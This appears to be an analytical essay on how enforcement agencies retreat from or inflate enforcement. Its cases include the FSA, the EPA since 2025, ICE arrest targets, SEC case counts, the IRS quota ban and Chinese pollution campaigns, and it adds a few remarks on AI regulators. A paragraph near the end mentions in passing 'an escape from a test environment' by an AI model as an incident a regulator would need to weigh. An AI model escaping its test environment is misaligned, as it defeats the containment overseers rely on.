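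The FSA's penalties followed a similar path. Its fines totaled £24.8 million in 2004, £5.3 million in 2007 and £89.1 million in 2010, but single large cases distort these totals. Without the largest fine in each year, the 2004 figure would be about £8 million and the 2010 figure about £56 million, so the drop before the crisis was small and the increase after it was large. The FSA also had a non-political reason for caution before 2007. In January 2005 a tribunal criticized its handling of a case against the insurer Legal & General, and the agency rewrote its enforcement procedures.

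By March 2009 Sants was saying that people should be "very frightened" of the FSA, and the agency won its first criminal conviction for insider dealing that month. Parliament abolished the FSA anyway in 2013, divided its work between two new regulators, and left competitiveness out of their duties. In 2023 Parliament restored competitiveness as a secondary objective.

### The EPA since March 2025

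On March 12, 2025, the EPA's acting head of enforcement sent staff a memorandum, *Implementing National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives Consistently with Executive Orders* (Hall, 2025). Staff were not to shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health or a statute expressly required it. Any action that would "unduly burden" energy production needed advance approval from the head of enforcement, a political appointee. Staff were also to stop concentrating on methane leaks from oil and gas sites, and to get approval before enforcing any rule that the agency was reconsidering. The memorandum ended with a statement that it changed no regulation.

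A second memorandum, in December 2025, made "compliance first" the guiding principle. It argued that staff had sometimes demanded more than the law required, which dragged out negotiations and delayed cleanup. Gorsuch made a similar argument in 1981, and it could be right in particular cases. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin put the point more politically, promising an end to "overzealous prosecution and partisan agendas", according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*.

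The EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine years, but only 49 of those ended in court, the fewest in the ten years the report covers. The figures also cover the last three and a half months of Biden's term, because the fiscal year began in October 2024.

The Environmental Integrity Project is an advocacy group founded by former EPA enforcement lawyers. Its *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) found that the Justice Department filed 16 civil suits for the EPA in the year after the inauguration on January 20, 2025, compared with 67 in Biden's first year, 86 in the first year of Trump's first term and 127 in the first year of Obama's second. Courts approved 40 settlements, 33 of them in cases begun under earlier presidents. *The Collapse of Environmental Enforcement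 Under Trump's EPA* (2026), by PEER, a group that represents public employees, counts 15 settlements, against 71 in Biden's first year. The groups evidently counted differently, but both found a drop of more than 60 percent.

Drinking-water cases made up nearly four-fifths of the growth in administrative cases from 2021 to fiscal 2025. The Environmental Integrity Project counted 2,000 administrative cases in fiscal 2025, up from 1,482 in 2021, and drinking-water cases rose from 152 to 556. Without them, the total grew by about 9 percent, and the fiscal 2025 total was 14 percent lower than in fiscal 2017.

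Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* reports that most of the drinking-water orders told local water systems to finish listing which of their pipes contain lead, and that the median cost of complying was less than $600. These orders made up more than a third of all the agency's administrative orders since Trump returned to office. Under recent presidents, about 60 percent of the EPA's administrative actions carried a fine and 40 percent only ordered a violator to comply, but those shares have since reversed. PEER's director told the news site that staff said their superiors were pushing them to issue such orders to raise the numbers. This is a secondhand claim from a critic, but the pattern of cases is consistent with it.

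A few measures of EPA enforcement rose in fiscal 2025. The agency's investigations led to charges against 156 criminal defendants, up from 121 the year before. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *EPA's Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives* describes the Trump administration's first year as a change of priorities more than a retreat. It cites cases over smuggled refrigerant gases, which fit the administration's interest in the border, but concedes that many of the year's cases started under Biden. An analysis by Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under Obama, attributed 93 percent of the year's civil penalties and ordered cleanup spending to Biden's EPA.

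The effect of the energy instructions is easiest to see in New Mexico. Capital & Main's *EPA Oil and Gas Enforcement Drops in New Mexico Under Trump* (2026) found 26 EPA inspection and enforcement records for oil and gas companies in the state in 2021, 10 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 up to November 4. An EPA spokesman called the decline "a baseless narrative" and said New Mexico takes the lead on air pollution. But the state's environment department reported fewer joint cases with the EPA, and those cases had relied on federal staff and aircraft. The annual counts are small and were in single digits for much of the 2010s, so 2021 and 2022 may have been the unusual years.

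The people who would bring environmental enforcement cases have been leaving. The EPA had lost more than a quarter of its workforce by the end of June 2026, according to Inside Climate News. The Justice Department's environment division lost a similar share, and in June the administration announced that it would replace "environment" with "energy" in the division's name (Drugmand, 2026, *DOJ’s Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say*). A former senior attorney in the division said that its political head must now approve every case.

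It is still unknown whether quick, cheap orders bring polluters into compliance sooner, because nobody has published a comparison of how long violators took to comply before and after the change. A former head of the Justice Department's environmental enforcement section argues in Justice Connection's *Justice Department Hamstrings Environmental Enforcement* that some violations can't be handled this way because the EPA's administrative powers don't cover them. The administration has one good piece of evidence on its side, in that weaker enforcement has not always meant dirtier air. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) notes that federal enforcement has been shrinking for about twenty years while most pollution kept falling. But much of that decline probably came from cheap natural gas replacing a great deal of coal, which doesn't fix problems such as leaking waste ponds.

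### What the retreats have in common

| Episode | Measure | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Guilty pleas as a share of federal convictions | 72% (1916) | Nearly 90% (1925) | Stayed high after repeal |
| EPA under Gorsuch | Civil cases referred for prosecution | 210 (1980) | 112 (1982) | 251 (1984) |
| FSA | Total fines | £24.8 million (2004) | £5.3 million (2007) | £89.1 million (2010) |
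| EPA since 2025 | Civil suits filed in a president's first year | 67 (2021) | 16 (2025) | No reversal so far |

At the EPA, enforcement that needed a superior's approval fell the most. A lawsuit has to pass through headquarters and then the Justice Department, and a political appointee can stop it at either point by doing nothing. Inspections and form letters need far less permission, so an agency can cut back on enforcement and still look busy. The mix of cases is therefore more informative than the total. Courts rarely step in because they usually leave the decision not to bring a case to the agency.

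In all four episodes, officials also favored informal or inexpensive ways to resolve violations, such as bulk guilty pleas, negotiation or orders without fines. These methods aren't necessarily lax, since a settlement that fixes the problem in a month may be better than a lawsuit that fixes it in five years. Ruckelshaus relied on negotiation too. They become lax when the company knows that nothing worse will follow. An agency that is reducing enforcement can even give up cases it has already won, as the FTC did when it withdrew its order against the AI writing service Rytr.

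Staff losses probably do the most lasting damage. After Gorsuch left the EPA, enforcement referrals recovered in a year and a half, but the workforce took about four years. The FSA is a partial exception, because its problem was too few supervisors on one bank, not a mass departure.

Scandal or disaster ended the retreats from enforcement at the EPA and the FSA, but people may be more likely to remember retreats that ended that way. The EPA's civil suits have declined since the 2010 congressional elections, under two Democratic presidents as well as Trump, and no scandal has reversed the decline. According to the Environmental Integrity Project's *EPA Enforcement Plummets to New Low Under Biden in Key Areas*, the agency closed an average of 210 civil court cases a year under Obama, 94 a year in Trump's first term, and fewer still in Biden's second year.

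All of these comparisons rely on the agency's record from earlier years. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and most state AI laws are almost as new. If these regulators' leaders wanted less enforcement from the start, there would be no earlier count to compare with theirs.

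## What happens when leaders want more enforcement and count it?

Leaders can quietly reduce enforcement by letting cases sit, but when they want more of it, they usually need to show results, and numbers are the easiest results to show.

Agencies count their cases for purposes such as planning staffing and reporting to the legislature. The count becomes a target when a leader compares this year's total with a predecessor's and headquarters asks regional managers why their totals are low. The managers start to favor staff who bring in more cases, even if nobody writes down a quota. Staff then look for cases that finish quickly, as the multitask model predicts. When those run short, managers can still raise the total by changing what counts as a case. In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell stated as a general rule that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure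 there is to corrupt it.

### Immigration arrests, 2025 to 2026

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. Most of them can legally be deported whether or not they have committed a crime, so ICE chooses whom to pursue from among millions.

President Trump's administration sent ICE two signals about that choice. Officials repeatedly promised to go after the "worst of the worst", meaning murderers, rapists and gang members. In May 2025, *Stephen Miller, Noem tell ICE to supercharge immigrant arrests* (Gibson and Kight, 2025) reported that Miller, a senior White House adviser, and Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, were demanding many more arrests. That month, Miller told Fox News that the administration was "looking to set" a minimum of 3,000 arrests a day, according to Bloomberg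 Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE*. ICE had averaged 660 a day in Trump's first 100 days.

Following both signals at once is hard. Before 2025, ICE mostly took custody of people whom the local police had already found and jailed. Finding a violent offender who is at large can take a team several days, while arresting someone who turns up for a scheduled check-in at an ICE office takes a few minutes.

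The arrest goal soon conflicted with the president's concern for some employers. On June 12, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that the crackdown was hurting farms and hotels. That evening a senior ICE official told regional offices to pause all worksite operations in agriculture, restaurants and hotels, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trump decides to pause ICE raids in agriculture, meatpacking, and hospitality*. On June 15 Trump called for more deportations from Los Angeles, Chicago and New York. On June 16 DHS leaders lifted the pause in a call to 30 field offices.

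Former officials told Reuters that the heads of field offices had worried about missing the 3,000 target without raids on those businesses, and that ICE's leaders said on the call that the target still applied (Reuters, in BusinessWorld's *ICE walks back limits on raids targeting farms, restaurants*). Reuters could not establish why the pause ended. The target may have been only one reason, since Miller and Tom Homan, Trump's border adviser, had both wanted more worksite arrests from the start, according to CBS News' *Trump officials lift short-lived pause on ICE arrests*.

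Six weeks later, the government denied in court that any target existed. A federal judge had restricted immigration stops in the Los Angeles area, and the appeals court hearing the case asked about the reported quota. The Justice Department (2025) answered on July 30 that nobody had directed ICE's leadership or field offices to meet "any numerical quota or target" for arrests. It acknowledged that the press might have quoted the White House adviser accurately, but said the goal had never become policy. It said ICE relied on "individualized assessments" and its available resources.

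The White House pressed for 2,000 arrests a day in the summer of 2026, and in the autumn ICE officials heard a new figure of about 19,000 a week, according to CBS News' *ICE unlikely to scale back crackdown, sources say*. A DHS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that there were "NO quotas on arrests" (*Secret Order to ICE Agents Revealed as Republicans Panic*). The press reports rest largely on anonymous officials and should be read with caution, but they have described targets more than once. The reports and the denial could both be accurate if leaders gave the number by telephone and never put it in a directive. A field office chief would have had reason to take a spoken number seriously, since Reuters reported that the White House had removed several ICE leaders while pressing for more arrests.

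#### Who ICE arrested

East, Patler and Cox (2026), in *ICE Arrests across Trump's First and Second Terms*, analyzed ICE's records of arrests from September 2015 to October 2025. The first two columns below come from a summary by their university, CU Boulder, *As ICE arrests reach record highs, percent with criminal record plummets* (2026). The third column is the product of the first two.

| Period | Arrests per day | Share with a criminal conviction | Convicted people arrested per day |
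|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's last year | About 300 | 79% | About 240 |
| Trump's first term, first 10 months | 435 | 70% | About 305 |
| Biden's last year | About 300 | 52% | About 160 |
| Trump's second term, first 10 months | 821 | 37% | About 305 |

The administration arrested almost twice as many convicted people per day as Biden's did, but no more than in 2017, when ICE made about half as many arrests overall. ICE made roughly 520 more arrests a day than in Biden's last year, and only about 28 percent of the additional people arrested had a conviction.

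The gap then widened. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) compares January 2026 with the second half of 2024, using individual ICE arrest records that the Deportation Data Project, a research group, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Arrests of people without convictions rose 8.7 times, arrests of people with nonviolent convictions doubled, and arrests of people with violent convictions rose by 37 percent. By July 2026, more than half of the people ICE arrested had no criminal record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ICE is arresting soaring numbers of immigrants with no criminal record* (2026).

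It is harder to say how much of this decline the target caused. Blair and Hausman point out that Biden's officials had told ICE to pass over many people in local jails who had no serious convictions, and that the new administration dropped those priorities. That change would have lowered the share of arrestees with convictions even without a target. East and colleagues found that the shift from jail arrests to street and workplace arrests explains part of the decline, but the share also fell among arrests made with the same tactic.

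The timing fits both explanations. The nonpartisan site FactCheck.org found in *As ICE Arrests Increased, a Higher Portion Had No U.S. Criminal Record* (2026) that 21.9 percent of those arrested in Trump's first three months had neither a conviction nor a pending charge. The share rose to 34.2 percent in the next three months, which included the May demand, and to 40.5 percent in the three after that. The Immigration Research Initiative's *Who Is ICE Arresting?* suggests that ICE first raised its numbers through local jails and turned to other arrests when those fell short. The target probably sped up a shift that began with the end of the old priorities.

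Money explains much of the growth in the total. Congress approved more than $170 billion for immigration enforcement in 2025, and ICE doubled its staff. But some of the arresting officers came from other work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposes the crackdown, counts among them 6,000 agents from Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that pursues drug smuggling, human trafficking and child exploitation. The arrest total doesn't show whether agents opened fewer trafficking cases as a result.

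#### What counts as a criminal

The government and its critics use different definitions of a criminal, and the choice moves the share from everyone to almost no one.

| Definition | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone ICE arrests, because all "committed a crime" by entering illegally | 100% | DHS spokesperson, August 2026 |
| Convictions or pending charges, as DHS reports them | Nearly 70% | DHS public statements |
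| Convictions or charges, in an internal DHS document | Nearly 60% | Arrests from January 2025 to January 2026 |
| Convictions only | 37% | Arrests from January to October 2025 |
| Charges or convictions for violent crimes | Under 14% | Same internal document |
| Charges or convictions for homicide or sexual assault | Under 2% | Same internal document |

The internal figures come from a CBS report that WTOP News carried as *Less than 14% of those ICE arrested had violent criminal records* (2026). The first definition fails by its own standard, because many of the people arrested entered legally and overstayed a visa, which is a civil violation. No one has publicly explained the difference between 70 and 60 percent. Officials have said many people without American records have foreign ones, but DHS has released no data on them.

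Counting pending charges is more defensible, since someone awaiting trial for a serious assault may be dangerous. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the charges are often minor and that courts regularly dismiss them. A DHS spokesperson made a fair objection to the word "violent", pointing out that the nonviolent category includes drug trafficking, burglary and distributing child pornography.

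Supporters of the crackdown can also reject the share as a measure. Art Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors stricter immigration controls, told The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that people without criminal records won't leave voluntarily unless they face a real threat of arrest. If the goal is to deport as many people as possible, arresting them is what the policy intends. The falling share is a distortion only when judged against the promise by Trump's officials to target the worst of the worst.

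In November 2026 DHS announced record totals for the fiscal year that ended in September, with more than 491,000 arrests and 483,200 deportations. Less than a week earlier, Trump had called the policy "too tough" (Rahman, 2026, *ICE Touts Record Arrest Numbers Days After Trump Called Policy 'Too Tough'*). Officials told CBS that they had received no instruction to ease off, and they took Miller's promotion to White House chief of staff as a sign that none was coming. The announcement did not give the number of deported people with criminal histories (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *ICE reports record immigration arrests and deportations since Trump's return*).

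### The Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013 to 2016

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud until it collapsed in 2008. Afterward, the agency had reason to look vigilant. In October 2013 its chair, Mary Jo White, a former federal prosecutor, said it would pursue even minor violations. She borrowed the idea from the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that tolerating small disorder invites serious crime.

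The SEC reported 686 enforcement actions in fiscal 2013, 755 in 2014, 807 in 2015 and 868 in 2016. Each of the last three totals was a record. Some of the new cases came in batches, such as the charges announced in September 2014 against 34 people and companies for reporting their shareholdings late. Late filing is a strict-liability violation, so the SEC doesn't have to prove intent. It can usually prove the violation by comparing two dates, while a fraud case can take years and fail at trial. Michael Piwowar, one of the SEC's Republican commissioners, objected that making every rule a priority leaves the agency with no priorities.

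The law professor Urska Velikonja found in *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016) that the SEC counted many cases two or three times in its totals and overstated the fines it ordered. An earlier draft covered 9,679 enforcement actions, according to The Intercept (2015).

Suppose the SEC sues a stockbroker for fraud and a court orders the broker to stop. The SEC then opens a second proceeding, based on the court's order, to bar the broker from the industry. One fraud has now produced two enforcement actions, although the second took little extra investigation. If the broker's partner goes through the same steps, the total may be three or four. The second proceeding is justified because it protects investors, but a count that includes it measures follow-up proceedings as well as new investigations.

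The SEC also moved cases between categories. In 2014, when it was promoting its pursuit of accounting fraud, it classified five cases over missing company reports as financial reporting and disclosure cases, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC using 'flawed metrics' to report enforcement actions*. It had not classified such cases that way before. This change and the double counting let it report an increase in accounting cases.

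After removing the duplicates, Velikonja found that the SEC's core enforcement had been roughly steady since 2002, with a growing share of strict-liability cases. The SEC's enforcement director, Andrew Ceresney, disagreed with a number of the study's observations, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015).

The SEC's later reports separated new cases from follow-on proceedings and late-filing cases against companies. New cases rose from 413 in fiscal 2014 to 507 in 2015 and 548 in 2016, but this is weaker evidence against Velikonja than it appears. A single program, in which underwriters and issuers of municipal bonds reported their own disclosure failures in return for standard settlements, produced 58 of the 2015 cases and about 85 of the 2016 ones. Without it, new cases would have risen from 413 to 449 and then to about 463, an increase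 of about 12 percent over two years instead of 33 percent. The program may have been an efficient way to correct a common fault, but its case count is a poor measure of how hard the SEC was looking for misconduct that people wanted to hide.

The inflated total was also misleading when it fell. In fiscal 2017, when Trump's appointees took over, the count dropped from 868 to 754, which Velikonja's *Behind the Annual SEC Enforcement Report* calls a moderate decline. Anyone who had accepted the earlier records as proof of toughness would have had to call this a retreat, even though the end of the municipal bond program accounts for about three-quarters of the drop.

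The SEC faced a different kind of pressure than ICE did. Several statutes let Congress cut an agency's budget for missing its performance targets, and Velikonja argues that agencies publish flawed numbers to protect their ability to enforce the law at all. If so, an accurate count could have cost the SEC money it needed for serious cases. Velikonja recommends that Congress stop threatening agencies' budgets over year-to-year changes. Better records would help too. GAO later found that the SEC had written procedures for recording enforcement data but none for compiling the statistics it published, and the SEC agreed to write some.

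### The Internal Revenue Service after 1998

Congress tried to solve the problem at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, by banning the targets. The ban came with so many other changes that its effect is hard to isolate.

In September 1997 the Senate Finance Committee held three days of hearings on the IRS. Taxpayers described ruinous collection efforts, and employees, some of them hidden behind screens, testified that managers pushed them to seize property and judged them by the amounts they collected. The agency's internal auditors then confirmed that managers in several districts had used enforcement statistics to press collection staff. At a second round of hearings in the spring of 1998, witnesses described armed raids and vendettas. GAO investigators later found no corroborating evidence that the criminal investigations described at the hearings had been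 retaliatory. The evidence that managers used statistics to press staff was therefore much stronger than the evidence for the most dramatic abuses.

Congress had in fact already banned quotas. A 1988 law forbade the IRS to evaluate collection staff by enforcement results or to set them production quotas, and managers had done it anyway. Section 1204 of the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act, which President Bill Clinton signed in July 1998, replaced that law with a broader one. It has three main parts:

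- The IRS may not use records of tax enforcement results to evaluate employees, or to impose or suggest production quotas or goals for them.
- It must use the fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers as one of the standards for evaluating employees.
- Supervisors must certify every quarter whether anyone has used enforcement results in a forbidden way.

Because section 1204 includes the word "suggest," a spoken hint violates it as surely as a written directive, which closes the loophole the government relied on in the ICE case. The IRS may still count some work, since its regulations distinguish enforcement results, such as seizures made or tax assessed, from neutral measures, such as how many cases a unit closed. A manager may also review whether an employee used good judgment in a particular case. Counting closed cases still favors quick ones, but it doesn't reward an employee for choosing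 a seizure over a payment plan.

Collection then collapsed. A levy takes money from a taxpayer's bank account or wages, and a seizure takes physical property such as a car or a house.

| Fiscal year | Levies | Seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | About 3.7 million | About 10,100 |
| 1998 | About 2.5 million | About 2,300 |
| 1999 | About 500,000 | 161 |
| 2000 | About 220,000 | 74 |

More than three-quarters of the decline in seizures came by the end of fiscal 1998, only ten weeks after Clinton signed the act and before the ban could have had much effect. The hearings and the embarrassment they caused better explain that part. Several other provisions took effect alongside section 1204. Section 1203 required the IRS to fire employees for ten kinds of misconduct, including some violations of taxpayers' rights, and staff feared that an angry taxpayer's complaint would end their careers. Taxpayers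 also gained the right to a hearing before most levies, and seizures needed more approvals. At the same time, the IRS was moving staff from enforcement to customer service.

The ban in section 1204 doesn't rule out vigorous collection. Levies passed their 1997 level in 2006 while the ban was still in force, but seizures never again reached a thousand a year. This may be the right outcome, because levies are mostly automated and cost the taxpayer less than losing a home or a business.

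The 1998 act also created the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) and told it to check compliance with section 1204 every year. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) continues that series. These audits have mostly found scattered lapses, such as a manager who cited enforcement results in an evaluation or a supervisor who certified late. The auditors work from documents, so they are unlikely to catch spoken remarks. Staff also have to report one another's misconduct, and TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) still includes a table of the section 1203 complaints that investigators have substantiated.

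### The case for counting

An agency that nobody measures can do very little for years. Outsiders could see the EPA's retreat after March 2025 only because they had earlier counts of its lawsuits, and the collapse in IRS collection was obvious for the same reason. Trump's advisers could make a similar argument about ICE, which had been arresting about 300 people a day while more than a million people in the country had final deportation orders.

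Targets can also improve a service. In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for hospitals in England and threatened managers who missed them. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such targets, and found that long waits fell more in England. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described problems with the same policy, including ambulances that queued outside emergency departments because the clock started only when the patient went in. Still, waiting time is close to what patients care about. Targets for arrests and lawsuits are riskier because those measures are further from the safety they are supposed to produce.

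Much of the damage comes from rewarding or dismissing people based on a count, and an agency can publish a count without doing either. The Deportation Data Project's records were more useful than the DHS totals because they described each person arrested, so readers could apply their own definition of a criminal.

### Measures that have worked better

One alternative is to weight cases by seriousness. Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at Cambridge built a crime index that weights each offense by the starting-point prison sentence, in days, in English sentencing guidelines. A murder counts for 5,475 days and a minor theft for about one, so a police force can't offset a rise in murders with a campaign against shoplifters. Any flaws in the guidelines carry over to the weights, and officers can still inflate a charge, but someone who wants a high score has to pursue serious cases.

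Another is to measure the harm the agency exists to reduce. In the early 1990s the Maine office of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ranked among the country's leaders in citations and fines, while Maine's workers had one of the worst injury rates. In 1993 the office offered the 200 employers with the most injury claims a choice between fixing hazards themselves and facing a thorough inspection. Nearly all chose to fix them, and they found many more hazards than inspectors had. Injury claims at these companies fell faster than in the rest of the state. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since companies picked for an unusually bad record tend to have a better one the next year. A federal court blocked a national version in 1999 because OSHA had introduced it without inviting public comment.

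Random selection removes that doubt. OSHA used lotteries to choose some of the workplaces it inspected between 1999 and 2014, so the inspected and uninspected sites were alike on average. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2023) found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries. An office judged by the injuries its inspections were predicted to prevent would have no reason to prefer easy sites.

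The IRS uses random audits to estimate what share of the tax due people pay voluntarily. The estimate has stayed between roughly 81 and 85 percent since the 1980s, both under quotas and after they were banned. It is a better measure of how well the tax system works than the number of seizures, but it changes too slowly and arrives too late for managers to judge this year's work by it, so agencies keep going back to counts of enforcement actions.

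Some of these methods would be easier to apply to AI than others. OSHA could compare thousands of workplaces, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, too few to learn much from a lottery. Serious incidents are also rare and hard to see from outside. A regulator judged on keeping the number of reported incidents low would have a reason not to ask about them, and AI companies would prefer not to report them. Weighting cases by seriousness would be easier to apply because it does not need a large sample, but someone would first have to decide how to weigh an escape from a test environment against a late safety report.

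## How long do the effects of an enforcement campaign last?

An enforcement campaign is a concentrated, time-limited push against one kind of violation, ordered from above, unlike an arrest target such as ICE's, which can stay in place for years. Chinese leaders have used campaigns against polluters, pirated discs, corrupt officials and, more recently, the misuse of AI. The best measurements of a campaign's lasting effects come from air pollution, because sensors keep recording after the inspectors leave.

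### From signal to routine

In the summer of 2004, the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij was doing fieldwork around Lake Dianchi, beside the southwestern Chinese city of Kunming. *Regulating Land and Pollution in China* (van Rooij 2006) describes two enforcement campaigns there that summer. Local officials had for years tolerated, and sometimes encouraged, unauthorized building on farmland. Then, under a national campaign to protect farmland, the district government called village leaders to conferences and gave them until July 15 to end or legalize every illegal use of land. The leaders knew this would cost local businesses a great deal, but they spent the following weeks pressing land users to pay. During a separate pollution campaign, the city's environmental bureau ran extra inspections at night. It caught one factory discharging waste illegally and found the evidence to fine several small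 chemical plants that had been obstructing its staff.

Campaigns usually begin when leaders in Beijing signal that a problem matters. Provinces and cities turn the signal into deadlines or quotas, local agencies carry out a burst of inspections and closures and report their totals, and the government announces success. In one six-day push in 2001, police in Sichuan province solved 6,706 crimes and arrested 19,446 people. After a campaign, agencies return to their routine, which van Rooij found to be "cooperative, informal and non-stringent" in Kunming. Officials there had to weigh the law against local livelihoods, and a campaign overrode that concern for only a few weeks. The 2004 farmland campaign was the third since 1997.

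Van Rooij's *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) treats this alternation of long lax periods and short harsh ones as a distinct enforcement style that also exists in the West. The head of an environmental bureau in Chengdu, quoted in *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, compared it to Tom and Jerry: "Jerrys don't behave when Tom's not around".

Signals from national leaders change what local enforcers do. *Cadre rotation and campaign mobilization in China's anticorruption enforcement* examined provincial records from 1998 to 2013 and found that enforcement responded strongly to national priorities, while transferring officials between posts made little difference.

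The numbers that officials report are less trustworthy. From 2004 the central government gave each province "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths in categories such as traffic and coal mining. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could lose a promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared reported deaths with the ceilings. Accidents are partly luck, so if the ceiling is 500 traffic deaths, an honest count should come to 503 about as often as 497. Instead, reported totals were often just under the ceiling and rarely just over it. Officials close to the limit in December may try harder to prevent accidents, but that could hardly place so many totals so precisely. Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives, which may reflect both fewer deaths and better concealment. The ceilings were a standing program, but officials in campaigns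 face similar targets with less time to meet them.

### What the sensors recorded

After severe smog in Beijing in January 2013, the central government decided to send its own inspectors to the provinces. Between the end of 2015 and late 2017, they spent about a month in each of the 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China, making unannounced visits to companies and taking complaints from the public. By the official count, the inspections led to about 29,000 companies being punished, 1,527 people being detained and about 18,000 officials being held accountable. Fines came to roughly $224 million, an average of less than $8,000 per company.

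*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) measures pollution around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, using the public air monitor nearest to each plant. Beijing sent inspectors to every province but revealed the order only shortly beforehand, so plants in cities not yet inspected could serve as a comparison group. In the final estimates, published in 2023, sulfur dioxide around the plants was 25 to 52 percent lower during the inspections than in the comparison group, then reverted by 54 to 62 percent on average after the inspections ended. The working paper could detect no remaining reduction about six to eight months after the inspectors left.

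About 80 percent of the plants already had a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust. Running one can cost as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin, so a plant saves money by leaving it off. To check whether plants had simply burned less coal, Karplus and Wu looked at nitrogen oxides around plants with no equipment for removing them, since those emissions rise and fall with output. Nitrogen oxides dropped by only 3 to 7 percent, so most of the fall in sulfur dioxide must have come from scrubbers. The plants already knew how to run them, and the month of inspections made it too risky to leave them off. After the inspectors left, plants produced 3 to 6 percent more than normal for nearly six months, apparently to make up for lost production.

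During the inspections, all kinds of plants cut pollution by similar amounts. Afterward, pollution rebounded sooner at state-owned plants that answered to higher levels of government than at those that answered to the city, probably because a city bureau has trouble punishing a company that outranks it. The central ministry could have stepped in, since it received the monitoring data throughout. Karplus and Wu suggest that Beijing ran such campaigns anyway because they may be the only acceptable way to bypass local governments, they collect information about local problems, and they let central leaders show effort while local officials take the blame.

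### Does repetition help?

While the first round was under way, it appeared to be a one-time event. After it ended, the government announced that inspections would return, and a second round ran from 2019 to 2022. Companies that expect another inspection have a reason to keep complying in the meantime.

*Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023) analyzes 16,870 yearly records of firms in six polluting industries from 2014 to 2018, including readings from monitors inside smokestacks. Before the inspections, firms that produced a larger share of their city's industrial output broke emission limits more often than other firms. Afterward, a firm's share made no significant difference. The local government had protected one company, the sauce maker Laoganma, by signing a contract that restricted inspections of its plant. The central team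 received 19 complaints about Laoganma's greasy fumes in three days, and officials summoned the company repeatedly that year. It eventually upgraded its technology and moved its factory. The 2025 version of the paper reports that the compliance gap between influential firms and others narrowed significantly, including between waves of inspection.

This finding is compatible with the rebound at power plants. Shen and colleagues measured the difference between influential firms and others, which can shrink even as total pollution rises again. A plant's emissions can also rise after inspectors leave and still stay under the legal limit. A tougher environmental law took effect in 2015, and power plants faced stricter standards in those years, so the inspections may not explain all of the improvement.

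City-level studies disagree. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that improvements in sulfur dioxide and coarse dust lasted after the first round, but gains in other pollutants did not. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found reductions in dust and carbon monoxide but none in sulfur dioxide. City averages reflect household heating and weather as well as factory emissions, so the plant-level results are a better guide to what companies did.

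Companies can also learn from repeated campaigns that they have little to fear. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Wu found that the second round of inspections had weaker effects as plants revised their view of how serious the campaign was. Direct attention from the central government to companies that outrank city governments may have prolonged the gains. Where pollution had returned to its old level after the first round, residents also filed fewer complaints about the air in the second, so inspectors lost some of their best informants.

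How long the effects last seems to depend more on who holds authority after the campaign than on how hard the campaign was. Between 2014 and 2016, China's central government summoned officials from badly polluted places for formal talks. Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* that the effects of such talks can last beyond the short term if the central government takes back real as well as formal authority.

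Liu, Lo and colleagues (2015), in *Campaign-style enforcement and regulatory compliance*, reached a related conclusion about the drive to save energy and cut emissions under the national plan for 2006 to 2010. They argue that a campaign works by moving resources and power toward a neglected rule, and that it succeeds when local officials get incentives to comply and a clear chain of command. In a commentary, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2015), Van Aken objected that the evidence came from self-interested reports by the officials in charge. The theory also left much of the variation between regions unexplained. The objection about self-interested reports is serious, given what Fisman and Wang found. Van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, report that in the longer run pollution enforcement in China has become stricter and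 more frequent but has had only minor effects on pollution.

### The same swing in technology

*High Wire* (2024), by the law professor Angela Zhang, describes a similar cycle in how China regulates its technology companies. Top leaders rely on regulators to report problems, and regulators rely on leaders for their careers. As long as leaders want the industry to grow, officials gain little by raising an alarm, and companies lobby for lenient treatment. When a crisis persuades leaders to act, agencies overshoot because each wants to show loyalty and few outside the party can restrain them. Investors panic, the economy suffers, and leaders signal agencies to ease off.

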